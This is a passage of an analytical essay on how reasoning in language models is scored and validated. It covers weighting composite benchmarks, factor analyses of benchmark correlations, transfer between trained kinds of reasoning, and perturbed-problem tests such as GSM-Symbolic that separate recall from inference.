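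A saturated part can still be worth keeping. A saturated deduction part, for example, would still lower the total score of a new model that was bad at deduction.

### Defining reasoning or estimating it

Evaluators can mean two quite different things by a reasoning score. They may think of reasoning as one ability that affects performance on all the tasks. Psychologists call this a reflective model, because the scores reflect the ability, much as several thermometers reflect one temperature. Sühr and colleagues write it as

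xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the ability, λᵢ is the loading of task i on it, νᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. The alternative is a formative model, in which the parts define what the total means:

η = τ + Σ γᵢyᵢ + δ

Here the yᵢ are the parts, the γᵢ are their weights, τ is a constant and δ is a remainder. The price of a basket of groceries is formed in the same way, but without the remainder. The prices of the bread and milk determine the total, not the other way round.

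Under a reflective model, the tasks are largely interchangeable and should correlate because they have a common cause. Dropping the planning puzzles would make the score less precise, but it would still measure the same ability. Under a formative model, the tasks needn't correlate, and dropping the planning puzzles would change what the score measures. For this reason, *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) treats checking that the parts cover the whole concept as mandatory for formative scores and merely useful for reflective ones.

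They also require different ways of choosing the weights. In a reflective model, the evaluator estimates them from data. If the errors are independent, the best weight for a task is proportional to λᵢ / Var(εᵢ), so tasks that track the ability closely and have little noise get the most weight. Suppose induction and deduction have loadings of 0.8 and planning has 0.4, with all scores standardised to a variance of 1. The error variances are then 0.36, 0.36 and 0.84, and planning gets about a fifth of the weight of either of the others. The low weight means that the planning test is a poor indicator of whatever the three tasks have in common, not that planning is unimportant.

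Loadings from human data may be wrong for language models. In a personality questionnaire studied by Sühr and colleagues, an item about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among people, but the loading was 0.25 when they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times. They concede that this approach is disputable, and a hundred answers from one model are not really comparable to answers from hundreds of different people. The result is still a good reason to check human loadings before using them for language models.

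In a formative model, the correlations between the parts don't determine their weights. Evaluators have to decide what they want "reasoning" to cover, or choose weights that predict some outcome. The second option also requires a judgment, because the weights depend on which outcome they choose. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* built a formative intelligence score from the parts of an American college admissions test and used it to predict how well people understand other minds. Only the language tests contributed, and mathematics added almost nothing. The weights would presumably have been very different if the outcome had been physics grades.

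Psychologists disagree about which model fits human intelligence. On the usual view, a general factor causes test performance. According to *Life Beyond "General Intelligence"*, IQ is instead an index of several specific abilities. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) accepts Boring's complaint, which its title restates. If the general factor has no causal role, the total score on an intelligence test is only a weighted sum, and choosing between two such sums is a practical matter that depends mainly on what they predict.

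The AGI score takes its list of abilities from CHC theory, which psychologists derived from correlations between tests, but its weights are formative. Hendrycks and colleagues set them by judgement and say they don't treat the reasoning tests as a strong proxy for overall intelligence. This is consistent as long as readers treat the seven points as a summary of five results. To treat them as an estimate of one underlying ability, readers would need separate evidence that such an ability exists in language models.

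### Profiles against a human sample

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose a cognitive profile instead of a total score. For each of their ten faculties, the profile gives the percentage of adults in a comparison sample that the system outperforms. Evaluators would give the system and the sample the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be large and representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

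They say a system below the median person on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many such tasks, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anybody in the sample on any faculty. The profiles they show are of hypothetical systems, so this is still a proposal.

A profile puts very different tasks on a common scale, which the HELM comparison lacked. But percentiles distort differences between scores. If nearly everyone scores between 88% and 92% on an easy task, four percentage points can take a model from the bottom of the human range to the top. And once two models outperform the whole sample, the profile can't show which is better.

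A profile doesn't get rid of weights either. Burnell and colleagues still need one score for reasoning, so they have to combine deduction, induction and its other parts. Requiring a system to be above the median on all ten faculties also combines scores, by applying the minimum rule to percentiles.

### Weights from item response theory

Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might give better scores for a faculty than averaging its tasks. The MITRE number series uses this method. The probability (P) of a correct answer depends on the solver's ability (θ), the item's difficulty (b) and how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones (a). Evaluators estimate a and b from the answers of many solvers. They can then estimate θ even for models that took different items, so a model that solves 60% of a hard set may get a higher θ than one that solves 80% of an easy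 set.

This method still relies on a weighted sum. Once a and b are known, the estimate of θ depends on a model's answers only through Σ aᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weights aᵢ come from data rather than from anyone's opinion about what matters.

The method also shows how little a saturated item reveals about a model's ability. An item provides a²P(1 − P) of information, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of solving it. An item that a model solves half the time gives 0.25a², while one it solves 99% of the time gives about 0.01a², or about 25 times less. Evaluators can use this to pick the most informative items for each model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested how well 25 items chosen this way could reproduce a composite score from several benchmarks.

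Combining the parts worked less well when they didn't measure the same thing. One composite combined three tests of when models refuse requests, without making sure that a high score meant the same thing on each. The models' abilities on the three tests had an average correlation of −0.18, so a model that did well on one tended to do slightly worse on another. Estimating such a total more efficiently doesn't make it coherent.

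A single θ thus assumes a reflective model with one ability. Researchers can relax this assumption by estimating several abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026), for example, estimates a separate ability for each language model on each benchmark. The result is again a profile, and anyone who wants one number has to weight the separate abilities.

Another difficulty is the choice of solvers. Psychologists can sample people from a population, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few originals. A different selection of models could give different values of a, and therefore different weights.

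### The case for one number

Despite these problems, publishing a weighted total alongside the separate scores helps people choose between models. If model A is better at induction and model B is better at planning, they have to decide how much each skill matters. Without a total, they will weigh the parts in their heads, probably less consistently than a formula would. Fixed weights also make it harder for a developer to advertise only the parts where its model beats the others.

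A total can be useful even if it doesn't measure any single ability. Sühr and colleagues, who strongly object to treating benchmark scores as measurements of intelligence, agree that rankings on shared tests have driven progress in machine learning. They cite studies in which researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition tests from scratch and found that accuracies changed but the order of the models stayed much the same. They add that these rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and that commercial language models are trained on different data.

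It therefore makes sense to publish the total with its parts and a check of how much the total depends on the weights. This check is easy for two models. A beats B whenever 0.3 times the weight of induction is more than 0.2 times the weight of deduction plus 0.7 times the weight of planning. If we count every possible set of weights equally, A wins in 18% of them. A reader who sees only the 4:2:1 total would think that the models were almost tied, with A slightly better. But A's lead requires an unusually strong emphasis on induction, which may be justified for some purposes but needs a reason.

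## Whether the parts belong to one capability

A weighted total can be useful even if induction, deduction and planning are unrelated. But people who say that one model reasons better than another usually think of reasoning as one ability that affects all three scores (the reflective reading of a total), so they expect a model that improves at syllogisms to improve at planning too.

Language models' scores on different kinds of reasoning tend to rise together, and researchers have studied why in two ways. Some compare the scores of many models. Others change a model, for instance by training it on one kind of reasoning, and see how this affects its scores on the other kinds.

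### Inferring a factor from correlations

The simplest model with a general factor is a version of the reflective model, with everything else that affects a score split into two parts:

score = loading × general factor + specific part + error

The loading is how strongly a test depends on the factor. The specific part is whatever else the test consistently requires, such as knowing the alphabet in a letter-series test. The error comes from chance events, such as lucky guesses.

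If two tests share only the general factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on it. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for induction, 0.8 for deduction and 0.5 for planning. Induction then correlates 0.72 with deduction and 0.45 with planning, and deduction correlates 0.40 with planning. Researchers observe only the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. The squared loading of induction is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, which gives a loading of 0.9. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so here the factor explains 81% of the variance in induction, 64% in deduction and 25% in planning, or 57% on average.

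We need at least four tests to check this model, because with only three, the three loadings are usually enough to reproduce any positive correlations. If we add a second planning test, also with a loading of 0.5, the model predicts a correlation of 0.25 between the two planning tests. If the observed correlation is 0.7, the planning tests share something that the induction and deduction tests lack, and one factor isn't enough.

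### Two early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from Stanford's HELM benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. These factors were moderately correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51.

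The two tasks that Burnell and colleagues had labelled deductive had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28 on the reasoning factor, compared with 0.96 for the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The researchers suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning. If so, induction and deduction would be fairly separate in language models. But tests of common misconceptions and social bias had the two highest loadings on the factor, and a task on recognising toxic comments had a loading of 0.83.

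A simpler explanation is that the reasoning factor mostly separates two closely related models from all the others. Two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, while the other 27 models scored between −0.60 and 1.04. These two account for 78% of the variance in the factor scores, so any task they did unusually well on will load on the factor. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, with 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

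For the 2024 published version of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, first released in 2023, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed similar ones until 591 remained. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, while mental tests taken by people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

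Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from CHC theory below the general factor, including fluid reasoning. That model produced impossible results (negative variances), and the one that fit had only a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. This does not show that fluid reasoning is the same as general ability in language models, because two of the three fluid reasoning tests were about arithmetic, and the third, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. HellaSwag correlated 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two arithmetic tests meant to measure the same ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of the three is a relatively pure measure of fluid reasoning. Their examples of better verbal measures include a letter series and a syllogism, neither of which was among the 12 tests.

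They also explain why the general factor might be stronger in models than in people. Half of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, and scores on most of the 12 were very reliable, so there was little random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The range of tests was also narrow, with no spatial tasks. The study is good evidence that scores on ordinary benchmarks rise together, but it provides little evidence about number series and syllogisms.

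### Other causes of a general factor

A general factor in language models could arise because larger models tend to do better on every test, even if the tests don't draw on a shared ability. Camera quality and battery quality would correlate across phones in the same way, because expensive phones tend to have better versions of both, although no part of a phone both takes pictures and stores power. If two tests each correlate 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, they correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

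In the study by Ilić and Gignac, scores on the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters. As a rough check on how much size could explain, suppose that two tests each correlate 0.54 with size and 0.73 with each other. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is

(0.73 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.62.

The number of parameters therefore can't explain most of the correlation, but cheap and expensive models also differ in other ways. Developers who can afford a large model can probably also afford more training data and more careful refinement, and both would raise scores on many tests at once.

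Another problem is that models are not independent cases, because many on a leaderboard can derive from the same original. Suppose 300 models descend from a strong original and 300 from a weak one. All the tests will correlate highly across the 600 models, even though the sample is more like two cases than 600. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. This suggests near-copies didn't distort the result much, but their filter for near-copies relied largely on the models' names, so it could miss models that have the same ancestor but different names.

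Even a real general factor describes differences between models, not what happens inside any one of them. The phone example shows that a correlation can exist without a shared part. Models can also use a shared ability without their scores correlating. If every model solves about 98% of syllogisms, deduction scores will correlate with hardly anything, even if the models use the same ability for syllogisms and planning. The best models have almost saturated several of these tests, so weak correlations among those tests would not be evidence of separate abilities.

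### Separating size from capability

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to remove the effect of model size, using data from 4,395 openly available models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The data covered 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including judging whether an argument is valid, working out the order of objects from clues, detecting sarcasm, and keeping track of objects that people swap.

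The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from model size, and correlated how far the models were above or below these curves. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

An ordinary factor analysis of the scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Size predicted about half of the variation in this factor. Kearns compared this analysis with a new model that makes two changes. It rescales each accuracy B as

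log((B − c) / (1 − B)),

where c is the accuracy from guessing. On a task with two options, this makes the step from 95% to 99% slightly larger than the step from 75% to 90%, since it is harder to eliminate the last few errors. The new model also makes each capability depend on size:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for size.

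Another analysis in the thesis undermines this conclusion. When Kearns analysed the rescaled scores without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same as before. So the dominant factor split because of the rescaling, not because of the allowance for size. The split also doesn't rule out a general ability. The factors in these models may correlate with one another, and in Carroll's scheme for people the general factor sits above several correlated abilities. The average correlation of 0.48 that remains after removing size is about as high as the usual figure for people.

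A second experiment also suggests that the tasks share something besides size. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of the models on that task and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared errors were:

| Prediction based on | All 19 tasks | Without the "temporal sequences" task |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Other task scores, by a standard method | 1.47 | 0.99 |
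| Other task scores and size, by Kearns's method | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The difference between the last two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). But both did far better than size alone, even without the one task that inflates all the averages. Model families may explain part of this advantage, because a model's scores on 18 tasks probably give a good idea of which original model it descends from.

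The four logical tasks could all be called deductive, because their answers follow with certainty from the information given, but they belong to three different factors. Evaluating Boolean expressions grouped with counting objects and reading tables. Judging arguments and ordering objects grouped with detecting sarcasm and judging causes. Tracking swapped objects grouped with working out when something could have happened. Perhaps performance depends more on how much a model must keep track of and on the kind of language in the task than on whether the task is deductive.

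### Comparing models with a common origin

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, addressed the problem of model families. They used the same leaderboard, but with overall scores on six benchmarks. For 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models, they could identify the base model, the original that had been trained further.

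For each of the eight most common base models, one study identified the three dimensions that best describe the differences among the models derived from it. The dimensions were nearly the same for five of the base models, including larger versions of Llama and Qwen, but clearly different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. The result of a factor analysis that pools all models therefore depends on which families are common in the sample.

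For the descendants of four similar base models, Jin and colleagues then fitted a causal model. In place of one ability that affects every test, it has a chain of three, in which each can affect those after it:

1. General reasoning, which relates most closely to BIG-Bench Hard and a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU.
2. Following instructions.
3. Advanced mathematics.

If the chain is right, training a model to follow instructions should also improve its mathematics. The researchers report on the paper's project page that three models scored higher on hard mathematics problems after further training on about 500 instruction-following examples. They suggest that some apparent gains in mathematics after such training come from following instructions better. A comparison with training on 500 examples of another kind would make this more convincing, since almost any further training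 might have raised the scores.

Differences in how well models follow instructions could create a general factor among reasoning tests. A model that doesn't use the required answer format loses marks on sequences, syllogisms and plans alike, however well it reasons.

The first part of the chain is less certain. When the researchers added two more base models, the general reasoning factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions. The link from following instructions to mathematics remained. The "general reasoning" factor also mixes in a lot of knowledge, so the chain can't show whether induction and deduction are one ability.

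There is a general factor in the statistical sense, and the number of parameters explains only part of it. The correlations don't show how much of the rest is a shared ability to reason and how much comes from the models' training data, their common origins or how they handle answer formats.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need to know. In their view, the aim should be generality, meaning good performance across a wide range of tasks, and a hidden trait called intelligence adds nothing to the measurement. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance,

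E[f(t)], for tasks t drawn from a distribution Q,

and they also want to know how success declines as tasks get harder, because two models with the same average can fail on different tasks.

This is a reasonable way to report results, but choosing Q means deciding how often each kind of task occurs, which is the same problem as choosing weights. It would also be useful to know whether performance on the tasks has a common cause. If one ability is behind both induction and planning, a developer can improve planning by training on number series, but otherwise that training won't help with planning.

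### Training on one kind of reasoning

Cao, Tan and colleagues tested this by training small models on one kind of reasoning and evaluating them on others. The induction task used their number series, described earlier. The deduction task was to find truth values that make a logical formula true. For example, in "(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not r)", r must be false, so p must be false and q must be true. The abduction task was to work backwards from a conclusion to the facts that would make it true. All three tasks used abstract symbols or numbers, so knowledge of the world didn't help.

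Cao and colleagues used two larger models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B, as teachers to generate five solutions to each of about 16,500 problems. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on these solutions with four methods. That made 16 combinations of student, teacher and method for each kind of reasoning.

Training on a task usually helped with that same task, by up to 56 percentage points for deduction, 46 for induction and 42 for abduction. The effects on the other tasks were less consistent. Training on deduction improved induction and abduction in nine of the 16 combinations each. Training on abduction improved deduction in only four and induction in five. The researchers call deduction a "universal donor" and rank it first for transfer, followed by induction and then abduction.

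Nine out of 16 is close to the eight or so we would expect if scores went up or down at random. However, many of the failures probably come from pairing Qwen3-8B with the Llama teacher, which was much worse at these problems than the Qwen teacher. When Qwen3-8B learned from the Llama teacher, its scores fell in 43 of 48 comparisons. In the remaining combinations, training on deduction probably helped more often than not.

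Before training, Qwen3-8B solved about 80% of the deduction problems. With the most successful training method, it solved 92% after training on deduction, 89% after training on number series and 75% after training on abduction. Training on number series thus produced about three-quarters of the improvement that training on deduction did, which suggests that the two tasks have something in common.

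What they have in common may not be a general ability to reason, though. The researchers also tested the students on detective puzzles, logic questions in ordinary language and other more realistic problems. The best average scores were:

| Trained on | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 70.1% | 58.7% |
| Induction | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| Abduction | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| All three | 69.0% | 56.1% |

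The training improved results on realistic problems by up to 14.6 percentage points, but the kind of reasoning the models were trained on changed results by only one to three points. Most of the improvement therefore came from something all the training sets contained. This could be a shared core of reasoning, or the habit of writing out steps or finishing with a clear answer.

The quality of the teacher's solutions also makes it less likely that a shared core of reasoning is the full explanation. The deduction averages in the table come from students of the Llama teacher, which solved only 33% of the deduction problems in the test set. The researchers removed very short answers but did not check the reasoning in the rest, so the students presumably learned from many wrong solutions. They may have learned what a careful solution looks like more than how to make valid inferences.

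Longer answers are another possible cause. A model that has learned to write more steps may do better on any problem with several steps, whatever its logical form. But length can't explain the ranking of the three kinds of reasoning, because both teachers produced their longest solutions for abduction, which transferred least. The Qwen teacher used 5,631 tokens on average for abduction, 2,507 for induction and 1,397 for deduction. Abduction may have transferred badly because the teaching material was poor. The researchers discarded about 45% of Qwen's abduction answers, which were empty or contained random strings.

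One could separate these explanations by training another group of students on a task that needs no inference, such as copying entries from a table, using solutions with the same length and layout. If that group improved as much on the detective puzzles, the gains would have little to do with deduction or induction.

The problems came from an earlier project, *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025), which treats deduction, induction and abduction as trainable "meta-abilities". In its example, a scientific assistant would use abduction to propose a hypothesis, deduction to test it and induction to generalise from the results. To check whether their model had learned the three abilities, the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for signs of each in the model's answers. Signs of all three appeared markedly more often than in the answers of an ordinary instruction-trained model.

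This is weaker evidence than a gain in accuracy. An answer can contain a deduction that is wrong or irrelevant, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. Cao and colleagues also point out that the earlier project trained a separate model for each kind of reasoning and then merged them, which makes it hard to tell what each kind contributed.

Researchers can also disable part of a model. Benchmark Profiling, a method presented at EMNLP 2025, disables the parameters linked to an ability and measures which benchmark scores fall. This tests whether abilities belong to one capability more directly than correlations do, because it examines the workings of a single model. If disabling the parameters linked to deduction also made the model fail at planning, the two abilities would seem to depend on some of the same parameters. But the model might need those parameters only to read the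 question, so an evaluator would also have to check that it could still do simple tasks, such as repeating the premises.

### The missing planning tests

Neither the factor studies nor the experiment by Cao and colleagues included a planning task, so they leave open whether planning belongs with induction and deduction. Planning might still be related to the experiment's deduction task, because satisfying a difficult formula can require a solver to try a truth value, follow its consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. Sokoban requires a similar kind of search but syllogisms don't, so training on formulas might help with planning even if training on syllogisms didn't.

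Even the planning tests may not all measure the same ability, since Gemini 3 Pro did well on the competition tasks but failed nearly all the trip-planning tasks in *DeepPlanning*.

To test whether induction, deduction and planning belong to one capability, a study would need at least two different tests of each, all hard enough to separate the models. It would also need models from many families, run with similar settings for written reasoning. If, after allowing for model size and family, scores on planning competition tasks and travel planning correlated no more closely with each other than with scores on syllogisms, there would be little reason to report a separate planning score. If they correlated more closely, a single reasoning score would hide a real difference between models.

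## What a correct answer shows about the reasoning behind it

All the scores discussed so far, separate or combined, count right answers. But a model can reach a right answer without reasoning. Take this school problem. Lee charges $33 to mow a lawn. One week he mowed 16 lawns and got tips of $10 each from three of his customers. He earned 33 × 16 + 3 × 10 = 558 dollars. A model might answer 558 for any of these reasons:

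- Recall: it saw the problem in training and remembers the answer.
- A shortcut: it follows a rule that usually works for such texts, such as multiplying every number of lawns by the price and adding $10 for every customer mentioned.
- Inference: it works out from the text what to calculate, and calculates it.

The original problem can't distinguish these, but altered versions can, because each source of the answer predicts different behaviour when the problem changes.

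| Version | Right answer | Recall gives | The shortcut gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 558 | 558 | 558 |
| New names: Priya washes cars | 558 | 558, if the model still recognises the problem | 558 |
| New numbers: $27, 14 lawns, four tips of $5 | 398 | 558 | 398, if it adjusts the tip |
| Irrelevant fact: Lee's neighbour also mowed 16 lawns | 558 | 558 | 1,086 |
| New rule: Lee damaged three lawns and pays those customers $10 each instead of getting tips | 498 | 558 | 558 |

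The problem and its last two versions come from *RE-IMAGINE* by Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025). Only inference produces the right answer in every row. Tests with scrambled alphabets and planning tasks with random names use the same method. Most work of this kind, however, starts from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists several such tests, including GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, and R-GSM, which reorders the facts in each problem.

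### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

The best-known of these tests is from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant fact. They tested 25 models, including these:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
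|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

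There is only weak evidence that models score lower when the names and numbers in a problem are changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that 100 original problems give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If Phi-3.5-mini gets 88 of 100 right, its true accuracy could be from about 80% to 93%, so its score of 82.1% on the new versions may not be a real drop. When they tested each model separately, they found that three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

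Two of those four results are doubtful. Apple's table lists the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b as for their instruction-trained variants, although each pair's scores on the original problems differ by at least 13 points. That looks like a copying error, and it affects one of the three significant falls and the only significant rise.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for eight of them. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Apple had reported no significant increase in range. After they adjusted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant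 for four of the eight.

Larger numbers matter because small models make arithmetic mistakes. In one of Apple's templates, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters the size of the model's total drop in accuracy, which was 5.9 points.

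The remaining drops seem to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program and an interpreter did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had chosen the right operations. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities before the solution, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

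These criticisms don't rule out that the models were recalling answers. With 100 templates, a test will often miss a real fall of five points. When Ivanova and colleagues compared seven roughly independent models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a later version of their paper that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but say that extensive testing would add little to the paper's main point. That point is about language models in general, though, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

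### Irrelevant facts

Irrelevant facts lower accuracy much more, and Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for all 25 models. In Apple's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

This looks like a shortcut, since small kiwis still count toward the total, but it may have other causes. Pupils learn that the numbers in a word problem are there for a reason, and some of the added facts are ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-4o. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant facts, so Opus wrote new ones. The three models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

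OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 added facts was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. For example, it accepted the fact that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. It rejected a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 problems whose added facts passed, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be chance.

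This is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the fall in the new test. It is weaker evidence about Apple's own problems, which may have been less ambiguous. The 117 problems that passed the filter may also have been easier, because other strong models probably find it easy to ignore a fact that GPT-5.5 confidently calls irrelevant. A second check by Opus kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, so the two models often disagreed about what was ambiguous. But the fall was indistinguishable from zero with either filter.

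### Three levels in RE-IMAGINE

Apple's researchers wrote their templates by hand, but Xu and colleagues at Microsoft automated the process in June 2025. As in *DeduCE*, a Python program supplies the right answer to each altered problem, but the researchers can change the program's logic as well as its numbers. GPT-4o then describes the change in words. As a check, it has to turn the new text back into a program that gives the right answer.

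They arrange the problems in three levels, inspired by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation":

1. Observe: the original problem.
2. Mutate: new numbers or an irrelevant fact, with the solution otherwise unchanged.
3. Imagine: an extra sentence that revises something the problem said earlier.

For example, if Janet reads 80 pages a day and Belinda reads 30, Janet reads 300 more pages in six days. A level-2 version might have Janet read 70 pages a day, which makes the difference 240. A level-3 version might keep the original numbers but add that Belinda reads only on days when Janet reads more than 100 pages. Belinda then reads nothing, so the difference is 80 × 6 = 480.

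The team tested 14 models from the Phi, Llama and GPT families, including OpenAI's o1-preview. Most got about 95% of the original problems right, but changing the numbers lowered nearly every model's accuracy by around ten points. Adding irrelevant facts reduced accuracy less, especially for the larger models. Level 3 problems were the hardest. Faulty problems can't explain all of this, since a check by hand found that at most 7% of each kind were invalid.

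Most of the altered problems need one more calculation than the originals, so Xu and colleagues also compared problems by their number of steps. The models did worse on level-3 problems with three steps than on original problems with seven. The researchers concluded that the alterations, not the extra steps, were the main cause of the fall in performance.

However, the number of calculations is only part of what makes level 3 difficult. The solver also has to notice that two sentences conflict and decide that the later one applies. The prompt also warned that the problem might be a trick question and told models to look for "irrelevant information, new assumptions or distractors". Some models may have taken the new rule for a distractor and ignored it. Most did much better when the worked examples paired original problems with altered ones, but those prompts also included the answer to the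 original version of the test problem, so it's unclear what helped.

### Results for models of 2026

Newer models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when problems are altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

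Given its results elsewhere, Opus 4.6 is more likely to have a specific difficulty with the altered text than to be as poor at mathematical reasoning as a model with seven billion parameters. Typing errors may cause a similar difficulty. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that they lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points when it used extended reasoning, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. The researchers take this to mean that reasoning amplifies the damage. But a typing error can hide a word needed for the solution, so a drop may also reflect trouble reading the question.

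*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) provides clearer evidence that a model recalled answers. In CRUXEval, a public benchmark, models predict what a short program will output. The researchers kept 684 programs and changed only their inputs, ten times each. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6% on the new inputs, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on them than on the originals. The new inputs are therefore probably not much harder in general, which makes it more likely that GPT-5.2 remembered some of the original answers.

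### What a fall in accuracy can prove

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share r of the original items and always gets those right. It solves the other items by inference, with probability q. If the altered items are equally hard and it remembers none of them, then

original accuracy = r + (1 − r)q and altered accuracy = q,

so that

r = (original accuracy − altered accuracy) / (1 − altered accuracy).

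For GPT-5.2 on the programs, r is 0.195 / 0.204, or about 96%. Under these assumptions, the model had memorised nearly the whole test but could also have solved 80% of the items without remembering them. So a large fall in score can be evidence of both contamination and considerable ability. It would show that the original score was too high, not that the model can't reason.

The assumption that the altered items are equally hard is often doubtful. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, an extra sentence can add a step or an ambiguity, and an automatic process can produce wrong answer keys. Evaluators can check for some of these problems by comparing models, as with Gemini 3 Pro above, or by letting the model use a calculator.

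People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of some tasks, such as Wason's card problem with letters and numbers, but we don't conclude that people who fail it can't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a schoolchild who really understood mathematics wouldn't vary as the models' did when only the names changed, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Ivanova and colleagues reply that people also make arithmetic mistakes and miscopy numbers. The studies with scrambled alphabets allowed a better comparison because they gave people the same altered items, and the models' scores did fall more than people's.

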